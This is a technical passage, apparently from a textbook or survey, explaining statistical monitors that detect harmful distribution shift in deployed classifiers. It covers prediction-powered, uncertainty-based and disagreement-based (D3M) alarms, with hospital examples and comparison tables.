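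An earlier monitor, which Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022, tracks the average risk since deployment, $\bar R_t$. The hospital computes an upper bound $U$ on the source risk that holds with probability at least $1-\delta_S$. It also computes lower bounds $L_t$ on $\bar R_t$ that all hold at once, for every $t$, with probability at least $1-\delta_T$. The alarm goes off when

$$L_t>U+\epsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

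where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase in risk that the hospital tolerates. If $\bar R_t$ never exceeds the source risk by more than this, an alarm requires one of the bounds to be wrong, which has a probability of at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$.

A monitor that tracks the average error since deployment is slow to detect a late change. Suppose the source error is 8%, the tolerance is 5 points, and the error jumps to 20% after 1,000 patients. The average passes 13% only after another 714 patients, and this delay would occur even if every risk were known exactly.

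### Monitoring with few labels

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the prediction-powered estimate in this monitor. At each step they combine a few labeled inputs with a larger batch of machine-labeled ones, and they choose $\eta$ from past data only, so each estimate stays unbiased. The false-alarm guarantee is the same as before and makes no assumption about the shift or the machine labels, but the labeled inputs still have to be a random sample of the current distribution. A drawback of the correction is that, with $\eta=1$, a single step's estimate can lie anywhere from $-1$ to 2, a range three times as wide as that of an ordinary loss.

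Each step in the experiments had one labeled and 15 unlabeled inputs, and the overall limit on false alarms was a generous 25%. The first experiment monitored an image classifier as noise gradually increased. The second monitored a small language model answering questions that became harder from step 200. All numbers in the table are approximate.

| Step at which... | Noisy images | Harder questions |
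|---|---|---|
| True average risk passed the limit | 600 | 280 |
| Prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm | 760 | 500 |
| Labels-only monitor raised an alarm | 800 | 530 |

The machine labels shortened the delay from 200 steps to 160 in the first case and from 250 to 220 in the second. These gains are modest and depend on the labeling model. In the question-answering task, the alarm came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 as the labeler and at step 509 with the weakest model. Without the adaptive choice of $\eta$, the alarm with the weakest model came at step 528, hardly earlier than with true labels alone. In a separate test without a harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target.

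### Monitoring with no labels

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that keep updating themselves on unlabeled inputs. This adaptation can delay a loss of accuracy, but it can also fail, and in extreme cases the model gives every input the same label. The paper's monitor applies the same alarm rule but replaces the labeled losses with the model's uncertainty, defined as one minus its highest class probability.

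For the error rate, the argument starts from an identity. Call an answer uncertain if the uncertainty is above some threshold. The share of wrong answers equals the share of uncertain answers, minus those that are uncertain but right, plus those that are confident but wrong. Schirmer and colleagues assume that, on average over time, the uncertain-but-right share exceeds its source value by no more than the confident-but-wrong share. It follows that

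$$\text{target error}\;\ge\;\text{uncertain share in target}-\text{uncertain-but-right share in source}.$$

The hospital can estimate the right-hand side from unlabeled target images and labeled source images. If the model is uncertain but correct for 7% of source patients and uncertain for 30% of target patients, the target error is at least 23%.

Now suppose a new scanner makes the images blurry but the classifier still reads them well. It gives uncertain answers for 30% of target patients (25% right and 5% wrong) and confident but wrong answers for another 2%. The assumption fails, since 25% is more than $7\%+2\%$. The true error is 7% but the bound is 23%, so the monitor raises a false alarm. The assumption limits false alarms, but even when it holds, the monitor can miss a rise in error. If the classifier becomes wrong on 20% of patients without becoming less confident, the uncertain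 share doesn't change and no alarm goes off.

Schirmer and colleagues re-tune the threshold on labeled source data each time the model adapts, and they limit false alarms to 20%. On photographs with severe noise, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method. It did not go off on unshifted photographs or on satellite images whose error rose but remained acceptable. It also detected a collapse that they induced by setting the learning rate too high. Uncertainty was a poor signal for methods that adapt only a network's last layer, so they replaced it with the distance between the image's features and the nearest class. They acknowledge that checking their assumption requires labels from the target. They had labels for these streams, and the assumption held apart from small violations early on and one persistent failure with a model that did not adapt.

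Zhang and colleagues included this monitor in their noisy-image test, and it raised no alarm in the period they studied. Their classifier did not adapt, the case Schirmer and colleagues had left for future work.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, bases its alarm on disagreement. It trains a classifier whose last layer represents many slightly different decision rules. For each batch of inputs, it samples some of these rules, measures how often each disagrees with the classifier's own answers, and records the highest rate. Repeating this on batches of held-out source data gives a reference distribution. D3M raises an alarm when a target batch's highest disagreement rate is above the 90th percentile of that distribution, so it also does so for about 10% of unshifted batches. The theoretical results on harmful and harmless shifts require assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

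The table compares D3M with Detectron, an earlier method that also uses disagreement but needs the training data and must fine-tune models during deployment. For each method, the table shows the share of batches that raised an alarm on three data sets where accuracy is known to drop.

| Detection rate by batch size | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
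| Heart disease, Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs, D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs, Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue slides, D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Tissue slides, Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

Detectron did better in most cases, and D3M's results on heart disease varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 33 points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming and present D3M mainly as easier to deploy, since it needs no training data once the model is in use.

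Another test of D3M used hospital records and a model that predicts death within 14 days. The model was trained on data from before 2018, and its performance hardly changed in later years. D3M raised few alarms, while some other detectors flagged the harmless change in the data. When the model was trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and the test data included more and more older patients, its performance fell and all the methods detected the drop.

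D3M tests each batch separately, so a hospital that ran it weekly at the 10% level would get about five false alarms a year even if the data never shifted. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an alarm could lead to a closer audit instead of immediate retraining. The hospital could then diagnose 200 randomly chosen patients to estimate the current error to within about four percentage points, whatever had caused the alarm.
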